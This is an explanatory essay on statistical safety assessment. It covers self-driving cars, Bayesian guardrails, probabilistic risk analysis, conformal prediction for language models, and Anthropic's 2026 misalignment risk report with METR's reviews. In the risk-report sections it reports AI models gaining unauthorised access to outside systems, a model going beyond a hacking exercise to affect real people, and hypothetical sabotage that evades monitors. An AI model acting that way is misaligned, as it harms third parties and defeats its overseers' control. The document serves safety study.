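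Better grounds for prior belief may come from the parts of the system around the model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that confidence in a self-driving car could rest on a simple safety subsystem that only brings the car to a safe stop and uses no machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A few lines of ordinary code can likewise stop a chat assistant from refunding more than $100, whatever the model outputs, but nobody knows how to write such a rule for dangerous medical advice.

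### Self-driving cars and the cost of one failure

Zhao and colleagues applied conservative inference to the question that RAND had asked about self-driving cars, which was how many miles without a death would show that a car is at least as safe as a human driver. Let $p$ be the human death rate per mile and $\varepsilon$ the developer's goal, a hundred times lower. Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the car meets the goal. In the worst case the rate is exactly $\varepsilon$ with probability $\theta$ and barely above $p$ otherwise. The distance needed for 95% confidence is then approximately

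$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{19(1-\theta)}{\theta},$$

where 19 comes from the odds of 19 to 1 that correspond to 95%.

An assessor who is 90% sure that a car meets the goal of being a hundred times safer than a human driver needs 69 million miles to become 95% sure that it is at least as safe as one, compared with 275 million in RAND's calculation. An assessor who is only 10% sure of the goal needs 476 million. The two methods agree when the assessor is about 50% sure. The 69 million miles only raise the first assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%, because someone who is 90% sure of the goal is already at least 90% sure that the car is as safe as a human driver. No distance would support a claim that the car is safer than the goal.

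Deaths during testing greatly change the mileage needed to support a safety claim. Zhao and colleagues considered a claim that a self-driving car is 20% safer than human drivers after 43 deaths in testing. Supporting it would take 6.4 billion miles in total with a uniform prior, and 79 billion using conservative inference with 90% prior confidence. With 43 deaths over 79 billion miles, the observed death rate would be a sixteenth of the claimed rate.

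The reason is that the assessor has said the rate is probably below $\varepsilon$ but not how far below. The worst prior therefore puts the whole 90% at the lowest conceivable rate, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in $10^{15}$ miles. A car that good would practically never have killed 43 people, so the deaths are strong evidence against the assessor's main reason for thinking the car safe. The figure of 79 billion miles thus depends on a lower limit that nobody can measure directly. If the limit were zero, even one death would reduce the conservative confidence to zero, and no number of further miles would restore it. Salako and Muhammad's study of future demands has a similar result. If the assessor states only one dividing point between low and high rates, a single failure makes the worst-case probability of future success zero.

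A failure would weaken the chat company's claim almost as much. If one of the 30,000 conversations were harmful, the company's confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000 would fall from 99% to 44%, given both of its stated beliefs. The confidence bound would rise only from one in 10,000 to one in 6,300.

Confidence after a failure can also depend on whether the log records the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether to override a self-driving car. It can intervene needlessly or miss a real danger, and a log may record that it failed without recording which error it made. Until a failure occurs, an assessor needs the same number of clean decisions with either kind of log. After one failure, an assessor with the less detailed log can regain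 95% confidence through further clean decisions. But if the log identifies the error and the assessor has stated only a minimum for the total error rate, the worst-case confidence falls to zero and stays there, because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that a good monitor would make only the other kind of error.

Permanent loss of confidence is an extreme result, and it doesn't occur if the assessor can defend a minimum rate for each kind of error. Still, it shows that leaving detail out of the data isn't cautious. If the chat company logged a failure only as "harmful", an assessor could not tell whether it was a rude reply or a kind of harm the company had thought practically impossible.

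### When clean results lower confidence

The calculations above assume that, for a given failure rate, conversations fail independently. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. Their model has two unknowns, the failure rate $x$ and the probability $\lambda$ that one failure is followed immediately by another. If $\lambda=x$, the runs are independent. If $\lambda=1$, the system either passes every test or fails every test, and its chance of passing them all is

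$$1-x,$$

however many there are. A system with a failure rate slightly above one in 10,000 would then pass a test of any length about 99.99% of the time.

Salako and Zhao found that if the assessor gives any probability at all to positively correlated runs, conservative confidence first rises as clean tests accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. A simplified version for the chat assistant shows why. Suppose the company considers three possibilities before testing:

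- a 90% chance that the failure rate is one in a million
- a 9% chance that it is one in 5,000
- a 1% chance that it is one in 5,000 and the grader is broken and passes everything

After 30,000 clean conversations, the company is 99% sure of the one-in-a-million rate. After 4.5 million it is only 50% sure, and after 10 million only 0.4%. An assistant with that failure rate would have about one chance in 22,000 of getting through 10 million conversations without a failure, whereas a broken grader would certainly report none. A clean record that long therefore suggests that the grader is broken. Salako and Zhao also mention the possibility that the tests happen to be unusually easy.

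A small doubt about whether tests are independent can change the result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure, but the assessor does not believe it could be free of faults. If the assessor assumes the tests are independent, they can be 99% sure that the failure rate is below one in 21,000. If they allow a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, that limit rises to one in ten.

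Confidence does not collapse if the system might have no faults at all, because a perfect system would also pass every test. If the first possibility in the chat example were a rate of exactly zero, the company's confidence would level off at 98.9%. The chance of perfection may help the makers of simple reactor protection software. But Salako and Zhao note that self-driving software cannot be expected to be perfect, and the same is true of a language model.

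A few failures can help, because a grader that flags some conversations is not passing everything. An isolated failure early in a long test therefore rules out perfect correlation and lets confidence grow again, although reaching a given level of confidence then takes many more clean tests. The chat company can plant known harmful conversations in the sample instead of waiting for a real failure. If the grader catches them, that rules out the 1% possibility that it is completely broken, but it would not show whether the real conversations were unusually easy. Salako and Zhao's model also covers only correlation between successive runs at a constant failure rate, so it cannot represent a software update or failures that recur at certain times of day.

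### Acting on the cautious theory

Conservative inference is used to judge a system before release. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, instead apply Bayesian reasoning to each action an AI system is about to take. They envisage a guardrail that estimates an upper limit on the probability that the action will cause harm, and blocks it if the limit is too high.

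Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes, the member with the correct theory may be the only one who expects harm and may be outvoted. If it always follows its most pessimistic member, it will never underestimate the risk, but one member with an absurd theory can veto everything. The researchers therefore take into account how well the evidence supports each theory.

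Let $P(\tau\mid D)$ be the posterior probability of theory $\tau$ given the data $D$, and let $h(\tau)$ be the probability of harm from the proposed action if $\tau$ is true. The guardrail picks the theory $\tilde\tau$ that maximizes $P(\tau\mid D)\,h(\tau)$ and uses $h(\tilde\tau)$ as its limit. Suppose three theories about an action have posterior probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and give probabilities of harm of 0.1%, 2% and 50%. The average probability of harm, weighted by the posterior, is about 3%. The products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.025, so the guardrail picks the third theory and uses a limit of 50%. If further data reduced the third theory's posterior probability to 0.1% and raised the second's to 29.9%, the guardrail would pick the second theory and the limit would fall to 2%.

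The proof is short. Call the true theory $\tau^*$. Because $\tilde\tau$ has the largest product,

$$P(\tilde\tau\mid D)\,h(\tilde\tau)\ \ge\ P(\tau^*\mid D)\,h(\tau^*).$$

With enough independent data from one fixed distribution, the true theory has the highest posterior probability. From then on, $P(\tau^*\mid D)$ is at least as large as $P(\tilde\tau\mid D)$, so the inequality can hold only if $h(\tilde\tau)$ is at least $h(\tau^*)$. The limit is then no lower than the true probability of harm.

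Above all, this requires the true theory to have some prior probability, because a theory that starts at zero stays at zero regardless of the data. Any list of theories that a developer could write down, or a machine could search, seems very unlikely to include a fully correct account of the world. Bengio and colleagues reply that if the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it. The posterior then still converges, but the safety limit may not hold. "Closest" means fitting the data best as a whole, and a theory could fit nearly all of the data and still be badly wrong about a rare harm.

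The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough. The true theory's advantage over a rival grows, on average, by a fixed amount per observation, and that amount is tiny if the two differ only about something rare. Suppose an assistant's true failure rate is one in a million, and a rival theory puts it at one in 10,000. The data would take about 32,000 conversations to favour the true theory by 20 to 1. That is close to the 30,000 clean conversations needed for the 95% confidence bound, because both calculations rely on the same scarce information. Until there is enough data, the limit can be too low. In the three-theory example, if the third theory were true, the guardrail's limit of 2% would be far below the real 50%.

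The convergence also requires the data to be independent draws from one distribution, and Bengio and colleagues give a counterexample where it fails without this condition. An agent's observations normally break the condition, since each action affects what the agent sees next. Bengio and colleagues derive a separate bound for such data, which also requires the true theory to have prior weight. This bound holds only with a certain probability, and raising that probability generally makes the bound looser, so the guardrail would block more harmless actions.

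Even if all these conditions held, computing the posteriors exactly for a rich set of theories would be infeasible, and Bengio and colleagues leave the errors of approximate methods as an open problem. Approximation is especially risky here because the limit may depend on a single improbable theory, which a search that concentrates on the most probable ones could easily miss. They also leave to future work how to obtain information about harm. An agent might interfere with that information by creating situations where harm goes unrecorded.

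## Probabilistic risk analysis of catastrophic pathways

The chat assistant's failure rate is the rate of dangerous answers, not of injuries. Suppose it gives 50 dangerously wrong answers a day about infant doses, one parent in ten follows such an answer without checking, and one such dose in a hundred causes serious injury. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.05 serious injuries a day, or about 18 a year. Testing the assistant can provide only the first of the three numbers.

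Probabilistic risk analysis is a method for estimating how likely such chains of events are and how much damage they would do. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, trace its rise to the Apollo space programme. The nuclear and chemical industries also use it. In 1981 the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick reduced it to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? The answers form a list,

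$$R=\{\langle s_i,\,p_i,\,x_i\rangle\},$$

in which $s_i$ is a scenario, $p_i$ its probability and $x_i$ the damage. Kaplan and Garrick defined risk as the whole list, not as the sum of probability times damage, because that sum is the same for one death every year as for an accident that kills 1,000 people once in 1,000 years.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each later event that could make things better or worse. Suppose a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply once in ten years on average. Its backup power then works or fails, and if it fails, the crew restores power in time or doesn't. If backup power fails one time in 100, and the crew is then too late one time in 10, the worst branch has a frequency of

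$$0.1\times0.01\times0.1=0.0001\ \text{per year},$$

or once in 10,000 years. The last factor must be the chance that the crew is late given that backup power has already failed, which may be worse than its chance on an ordinary day.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes, and can supply the 1 in 100 for backup power. Say the plant has two generators, either of which is enough, and both feed through one switch. Backup power fails if both generators fail or if the switch fails. If each generator fails 5% of the time and the switch 0.75% of the time, the total is about

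$$0.05\times0.05+0.0075=0.01.$$

The probabilities of causes that must occur together multiply, and those of alternative causes approximately add when the causes are rare. In this tree, the switch accounts for three quarters of the failures, even though it is much more reliable than either generator.

Engineers have records of how often generators and switches fail. Where no records exist, they use expert elicitation, a structured way of asking specialists for probabilities. In the IDEA protocol, a common version, each expert gives a private estimate, sees and discusses the others' estimates and reasons, and then revises in private. An analyst combines the revised estimates.

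The experts give ranges as well as best estimates. Monte Carlo simulation carries these ranges through the tree by picking a value for each factor from its range, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. The result is a distribution for the final answer instead of a single number.

### From a benchmark score to an estimate of harm

A language model doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. Wisakanto and colleagues add that AI systems can find failure paths that no engineer has anticipated, and compare assessing their risk to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic. They therefore start with what the system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. Assessors place likelihood and severity in bands that each span about a factor of ten, because the evidence can't support finer estimates.

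Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, want numbers with ranges. They developed their method on cyberattacks, where AI already adds to the risk and the damage comes in dollars. Each model covers one scenario, meaning a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. The expected damage per year is

$$R=N\times A\times P\times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each makes per year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage from a success. $P$ is itself a product, with one factor for each step of the attack.

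Experts first estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI. The analysts then choose indicators of what a model can do, such as its score on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, and the experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had a model with a given score. In a hypothetical example, an attack has four steps with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, and experts think that a model scoring 60% would raise the first to 0.6 and the last to 0.3.

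| Factor | Without AI | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 5 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3.6% |
| Damage per success | $2 million | $2 million |
| Expected damage per year | $20 million | $57.6 million |

The benchmark score enters the risk models only through the experts' judgment of what it means for real attacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that little data exists on harm AI has caused, which makes the risk models hard to check. They also use language models as extra estimators, because few people know both AI and the relevant kind of crime. They first compared the language models' answers with those of human experts.

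The ranges matter as much as the best estimates. Suppose each of the four factors in the first column has a 90% range that extends a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product extends a factor of nine in either direction, from $2.2 million to $180 million. The average is $49 million, compared with $20 million from multiplying the best estimates, because the true value can be many more dollars above the best estimate than below it. If the same experts are too optimistic or too pessimistic about all four factors, the errors move together and the range extends a factor of 81 in either direction.

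### Scenarios missing from the list

Critics of risk analysis often object that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a scenario called "other" for everything not on the list. The analyst then has to judge how much probability to assign to "other", rather than make the list complete.

A long operating record helps to show how rare unlisted kinds of accident are. If a fleet of reactors has run for 10,000 reactor-years without one, the failure-free bound puts their rate below about one in 3,300 per reactor-year, assuming the reactors stay much the same. AI developers have no comparable record, since each new model may be able to do things that earlier ones could not.

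A small chance that the list of scenarios is incomplete can add more risk than all the listed scenarios combined. Suppose the listed scenarios add up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the list omits a pathway, and that pathway would lead to catastrophe one time in 10, this possibility adds another 1 in 1,000. The total is then eleven times the original estimate, and studying the listed scenarios more closely would hardly change it.

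Wisakanto and colleagues respond by searching for hazards systematically and leaving an ample buffer for those the search misses. The search can find more hazards, but choosing the buffer's size still takes judgment.

### Factors that fail together

Suppose a catastrophe requires an AI system to attempt serious sabotage, an automated monitor to miss it, and human reviewers to miss it too. With probabilities of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.1, the product is one in 10,000. Now suppose there is a 0.5% chance of some common cause that raises all three factors to 0.5. The system might, for example, be far more capable than its developer believes. The probability becomes

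$$0.995\times0.0001+0.005\times0.5^3\approx0.00072,$$

or about seven in 10,000. The common cause contributes more than six of those seven, although it is very unlikely and none of the original factors was wrong by itself.

In a nuclear plant, a common cause of failure can be ordinary. At Browns Ferry in Alabama in 1975, workers using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to cables that served several safety systems. Nuclear analysts now account for such events by attributing a share of each component's failures to common causes. If 10% of the generator failures in the earlier example disable both generators, the chance of losing both rises from 0.25% to about 0.7%.

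John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption for software in 1986. Some engineers had hoped to get very reliable results by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, then ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed together.

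The students had worked separately, but some parts of the problem were hard for all of them. Separate development is therefore not enough to justify multiplying failure probabilities, although one experiment with student programs cannot show how strong the dependence will be elsewhere. A company that uses one language model to check another has even less reason to multiply their failure probabilities, particularly if both models learned from similar data.

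Murray and colleagues recognise that simple ways of combining probabilities often assume independence without good reason, but they think that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation let them reach conclusions with high confidence. Simulation alone can't justify that confidence, because if the computer draws each factor separately, it builds the independence assumption into every run. The analyst has to specify how the factors vary together, usually with no more data on this than on the factors themselves.

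### How accurate experts are

Experts are well calibrated if the events they give a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. An analyst can check this with questions whose answers are already known or soon will be. For rare catastrophes, the arithmetic is the same as in failure-free testing. To support forecasts of one in 1,000, an analyst would need about 3,000 of them in which the event did not happen.

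The space shuttle is one of the few cases in which estimates of catastrophic risk could later be compared with an actual loss rate. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, he found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 flights to one in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the lower. NASA lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and later *Columbia*, in the programme's 135 flights, or one in 68. The engineers' estimates were close to this rate, but averaging the two groups' estimates on a logarithmic scale would have given about one in 3,000.

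Experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by large factors. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on ordinary forecasting questions) how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. At least one group must be badly calibrated on this question, but no track record shows which.

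Getting calibrated answers from people about their own work may not be much easier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, raised this problem about a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns AI that automates AI research, METR cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get such answers from surveys like those in Anthropic's report.

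### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to real models. Its most formal part concerns misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. It considers the risk that a model working inside a powerful organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for instance by altering the results of safety research, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The assessment covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model, "Model 2", as they stood on 15 July 2026.

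Anthropic divides the expected harm into three parts:

$$R=R_{\text{listed}}+R_{\text{other}}+R_{\text{engineered}}.$$

The first covers misalignment that arises by itself and causes harm through one of eight listed pathways. The second covers the same kind of misalignment acting through any other pathway, and the third covers misalignment that somebody put there deliberately. Anthropic then splits the first part by type of misalignment and breaks each type into factors, roughly how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and whether safeguards would fail to stop it. The ratings are verbal:

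| Type of misalignment | Likelihood or expected harm | Would safeguards prevent catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Known to exist; expected harm low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe, present in most situations | Very unlikely | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe, present only in some situations | Expected harm low | Likely |

Verbal ratings such as "low" cannot be meaningfully multiplied. If "low" could mean anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the product of two low factors could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Anthropic's claims also all have to be true together. Someone who is 95% sure of each of eight claims can be only 66% sure of all eight if the doubts are unrelated. If the doubts overlap completely, they can be 95% sure of all eight, but a single mistake would then invalidate the whole argument.

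Kaplan and Garrick's "other" scenario appears as $R_{\text{other}}$, which Anthropic rates as low under the heading "Threat modeling is sufficient". The main support for this rating is that Anthropic considered the possibilities carefully and found no further pathway that mattered. An earlier pilot report had nine pathways; *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes that report as the product of six months' work. The number of pathways means little, since analysts can split or merge them, but neither list shows how much probability lies outside it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the main threat models in Anthropic's report, which also cover automated research and chemical and biological weapons, leave out cyberattacks.

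Much of the argument relies on Anthropic not having observed severe misalignment. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely Anthropic would have been to notice such misalignment if it existed. Suppose the prior probability of severe misalignment is 10%. If Anthropic had a 90% chance of noticing it, observing none reduces the probability to 1.1%. If the chance of noticing it was only 10%, the probability falls only to 9.1%.

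Much therefore depends on Anthropic's first claim, that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. If the claim is false, the reassuring observations are much weaker evidence and the safeguards are also less likely to work, so nearly every row of the table could be wrong for the same reason. Anthropic lists this possibility among the assessment's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

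Later events showed that Anthropic's searches could miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet, and reported three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which Anthropic found in August while preparing material for METR. It was in a set of transcripts that the July search had overlooked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

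The larger scan is much better evidence than the first. It found all four known incidents, but by the calculation used earlier for failure-free tests, that result is statistically compatible with a scan that catches only 47% of incidents. The unknown incidents may also be harder to spot than the known ones.

The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate set of incidents on 4 August. In 9 of its 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic had not examined those transcripts when it published its risk report ten days later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October. The institute had intentionally allowed internet access, and the model ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so 9 in 43 is not a failure rate for ordinary use. But the incidents show that the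 risk report's statement of what Anthropic had not observed was already out of date in one respect when the report was published.

Anthropic's overall rating of misalignment risk rose during 2026. In February it called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and in April it still rated the risk "very low", but higher than for earlier models. In its August report it raised the rating to "low", which Axios (2026), in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, linked to the cybersecurity incidents. In a later document on newer models, Anthropic attributed the change to increased uncertainty after those incidents. That is a legitimate reason, because greater uncertainty can raise the average risk even if the best estimate stays the same, as in the cyberattack example. But without numbers, people outside the company can't tell how much higher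 "low" is than "very low".

### METR's reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the misalignment argument on behalf of METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low in July. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed the risk if it had been higher.

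The two organisations therefore reached the same rating for different reasons. If the risk is low because misalignment is rare and safeguards catch it, the rating might still hold for more capable models, but the case weakens with each increase in capability if it depends on models not yet being able to do enough damage.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after receiving comments but did not alter its conclusions.

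METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), including extensive data that Anthropic had not published. It again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but that shared verdict leaves out a disagreement, since METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### When a weak number is still useful

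The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also asks developers for estimates of this kind. Following the Code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, a category that includes large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Their methods must be at least as good as the state of the art, but they may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a table of likelihood against impact, or a verbal score such as "moderate". A developer can therefore meet the requirement with an estimate too imprecise for later events to contradict.

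Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates partly because they are easier to refute. A forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to refute, but if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays level, its makers know they have to revise something. Murray and colleagues also argue that drawing up the scenarios is useful before anyone attaches a number, because it shows which step holds an attacker back and where another test would reduce the most uncertainty.

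Some conclusions hold even when the total is unreliable, provided the tree is right. In the reactor example, the switch causes three quarters of backup power failures whether the plant loses its outside supply once in ten years or once a year, so fixing the switch comes first. In the example of attempted sabotage, the calculation shows that learning more about the common cause would be more useful than refining the 0.01.

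In 1975 the US Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk analysis of nuclear power plants, estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. An independent committee that reviewed the study in 1978 could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, and concluded that it had greatly understated their uncertainty. The committee still urged the regulator to use event and fault trees more widely.

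Making a factor explicit also lets people check it. Anthropic relies on filters to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. An analyst who had assumed that the filters would miss one dangerous request in 100 would have underestimated the probability of that branch of the tree by a factor of 100 for those chats, because the filters would have missed every such request.

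## Conformal prediction and the exchangeability it needs

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers and limits how often that set will miss the correct one. It doesn't require anyone to judge which scenarios to include, as event trees do, or which prior to use, as Bayesian analysis does. The limit holds for any model, however poor, as long as the next case is exchangeable with the past ones.

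### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose the chat company has a classifier that sorts users' messages into categories such as "harmless", "medical" and "self-harm", and gives each category a probability. The company wants a set of categories that contains the right one at least 90% of the time. That probability is the set's coverage, and $\alpha$ is the miss rate the company will accept, here 10%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common version of the method, split conformal prediction:

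1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when answer $y$ fits input $x$ badly. Here it can be 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to category $y$.
2. Take a calibration set of $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training the classifier or choosing the score. Calculate the score of the correct answer in each.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest. The threshold $\hat q$ is the score in position $k=(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. If $k$ is larger than $n$, the threshold is infinite.
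4. For a new input, return every answer with a score of at most $\hat q$.

With 99 calibration cases, $k$ is 90. If the 90th lowest score is 0.72, the company returns every category the classifier rates at 28% or higher. A message rated 60% medical, 30% self-harm and 10% harmless gets the set "medical or self-harm".

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a short proof that this works. Let $S_{n+1}$ be the score of the correct answer in the new case. If the $n+1$ cases are exchangeable, so are their scores. Leaving ties aside, the new score is therefore equally likely to be the lowest of them all, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. It is at most $\hat q$ exactly when it is among the $k$ lowest of the $n+1$ scores, so

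$$P(S_{n+1}\le\hat q)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ \ge\ 1-\alpha.$$

Ties can only raise the coverage. The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, so a bad classifier gets the same coverage as a good one. But it needs larger sets, and a set that lists every category is useless to the company.

### A threshold at the highest of 30,000 scores

The company might also have a program that rates how dangerous each conversation looks. It could run the program on the 30,000 graded conversations and block any future conversation that scores higher than all of them. The next score is equally likely to take any of 30,001 places in the ranking, so the chance that it ranks highest and the conversation is blocked is at most one in 30,001, or about 333 conversations a day.

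With this sample, no stricter limit is possible. For a limit of one in a million, the formula selects the score in position 30,001, but the sample has only 30,000 scores, so the threshold becomes infinite. The company would need at least 999,999 calibration cases for that limit.

The limit is a third of the failure-free bound of one in 10,000, but it is an average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. In an unlucky set, even the highest score is rather low. The calculation behind the failure-free bound also gives a 5% chance that more than one in 10,000 future conversations will score above the threshold.

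This threshold also limits how often the company blocks a conversation, not how often it lets a harmful one through. Dobriban's example does the same, setting a threshold that keeps an assistant's refusal rate below a chosen level. To limit missed harm, the company would have to calibrate on harmful conversations. If it had 99 of them and set the threshold at their lowest score, the next harmful conversation would score below it with a probability of at most one in 100. The 30,000 clean conversations can't supply these, and any that the company writes itself may not be exchangeable with the harmful conversations users really have.

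### Subgroups, single inputs and selected cases

The limit on misses applies to the average over all cases, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Users often need conditional coverage, which holds for a particular kind of case, and the two can differ widely. Suppose infant-dose questions make up one in 100,000 conversations, and a conformal method misses the right answer in at most one conversation in 10,000. The method could miss on every infant-dose question and still meet that limit.

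If the company has defined the groups in advance, it can calibrate each one separately, a technique called Mondrian conformal prediction. Each group needs its own calibration set. A limit of one in 10,000 for infant-dose questions requires 9,999 labelled examples of them. To find that many, the company would have to search about a billion conversations, or 100 days of traffic.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input under arbitrary continuous distributions. If no input occurs twice, the calibration set does not contain the new input, so the analyst has to assume that similar inputs behave alike.

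A message picked for looking dangerous is not exchangeable with an ordinary calibration case. If staff review the 1% of messages that look most dangerous, a classifier with 90% coverage overall could be wrong about every one of them, because the 10% it misses could include that entire 1%. The company can avoid this by calibrating only on past messages that the same rule would have picked. That leaves about 300 of 30,000 messages, so the strictest possible limit becomes one in 301.

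### Conformal risk control and language models

A language model's answer is rarely one item from a short list, so most applications to language models use a generalization called conformal risk control. It works for any failure that can only become more common as some setting becomes looser. Let $L_\lambda(i)$ be 1 if the system fails on calibration case $i$ at setting $\lambda$, and 0 otherwise. The analyst picks the loosest setting for which

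$$\frac{1+\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_\lambda(i)}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

The extra 1 in the numerator is for the next case, which is assumed to fail. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues, 2026) sketches the proof. At the chosen setting, at most $\alpha(n+1)-1$ calibration cases fail. If the next case also fails, it is one of at most $\alpha(n+1)$ failures among $n+1$ exchangeable cases, and the chance of that is at most $\alpha$. Even with no failures among 30,000 calibration cases, the left-hand side is 1/30,001.

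Cheung and colleagues apply the rule to models' written reasoning, which often starts well and then goes wrong. Their method scores each step for its risk of error and keeps the steps before the first one that exceeds a calibrated threshold. In one example, a boy with 90 trading cards loses 8 water cards and buys 14 grass cards, and the task is to find what percentage of his cards are now water cards. The model correctly calculated the original total and the 32 remaining water cards, but did not subtract the lost cards when it calculated the new total. That step's risk score was 0.473, above the threshold of 0.156, so the method kept only the two correct steps. A model that continued from those steps got the right answer, 33%.

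With the probability of keeping an error limited to 5%, the method retained 97.2% of the steps on a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 95.8% for a method that accepts or rejects each solution whole. On a set of school word problems, it retained 81.6%, compared with 77.9% for the other method, but the 81.6% figure has a margin of error of 4.3 points.

Factuality filtering applies similar reasoning to factual claims. As Dobriban describes it, one model writes an answer, a second deletes claims from it in successive rounds, and a third checks whether anything left contradicts a reference answer. Calibration determines how many rounds are needed for the remaining text to be error-free with, say, 90% probability. With 999 calibration questions, up to 99 of the filtered answers may still contain an error. The filter can always meet its target, because an answer with every claim deleted contains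 no errors. Its usefulness therefore depends on how many claims survive. Dobriban noted in 2025 that methods like these were mostly still in research and not in mainstream products.

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) ask how many answers a model can give to the same prompt before one is unsafe. For each new prompt, they want a number $L$ such that, with 90% probability, the first unsafe answer comes no earlier than the $L$th. If each answer to a prompt independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, $L$ should be about 106.

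Most prompts yield no unsafe answer before the testing budget runs out. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while most of the patients are still alive, and Davidov and colleagues borrow their methods. They decide in advance how many answers to sample for each prompt, train a model to predict how many answers it will take to get an unsafe one, and then calibrate its predictions. To correct for prompts that might have been sampled too briefly, they weight each prompt by the inverse of its known chance of being sampled long enough. They tested the method on Llama 3.2 with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection meant to elicit toxic text.

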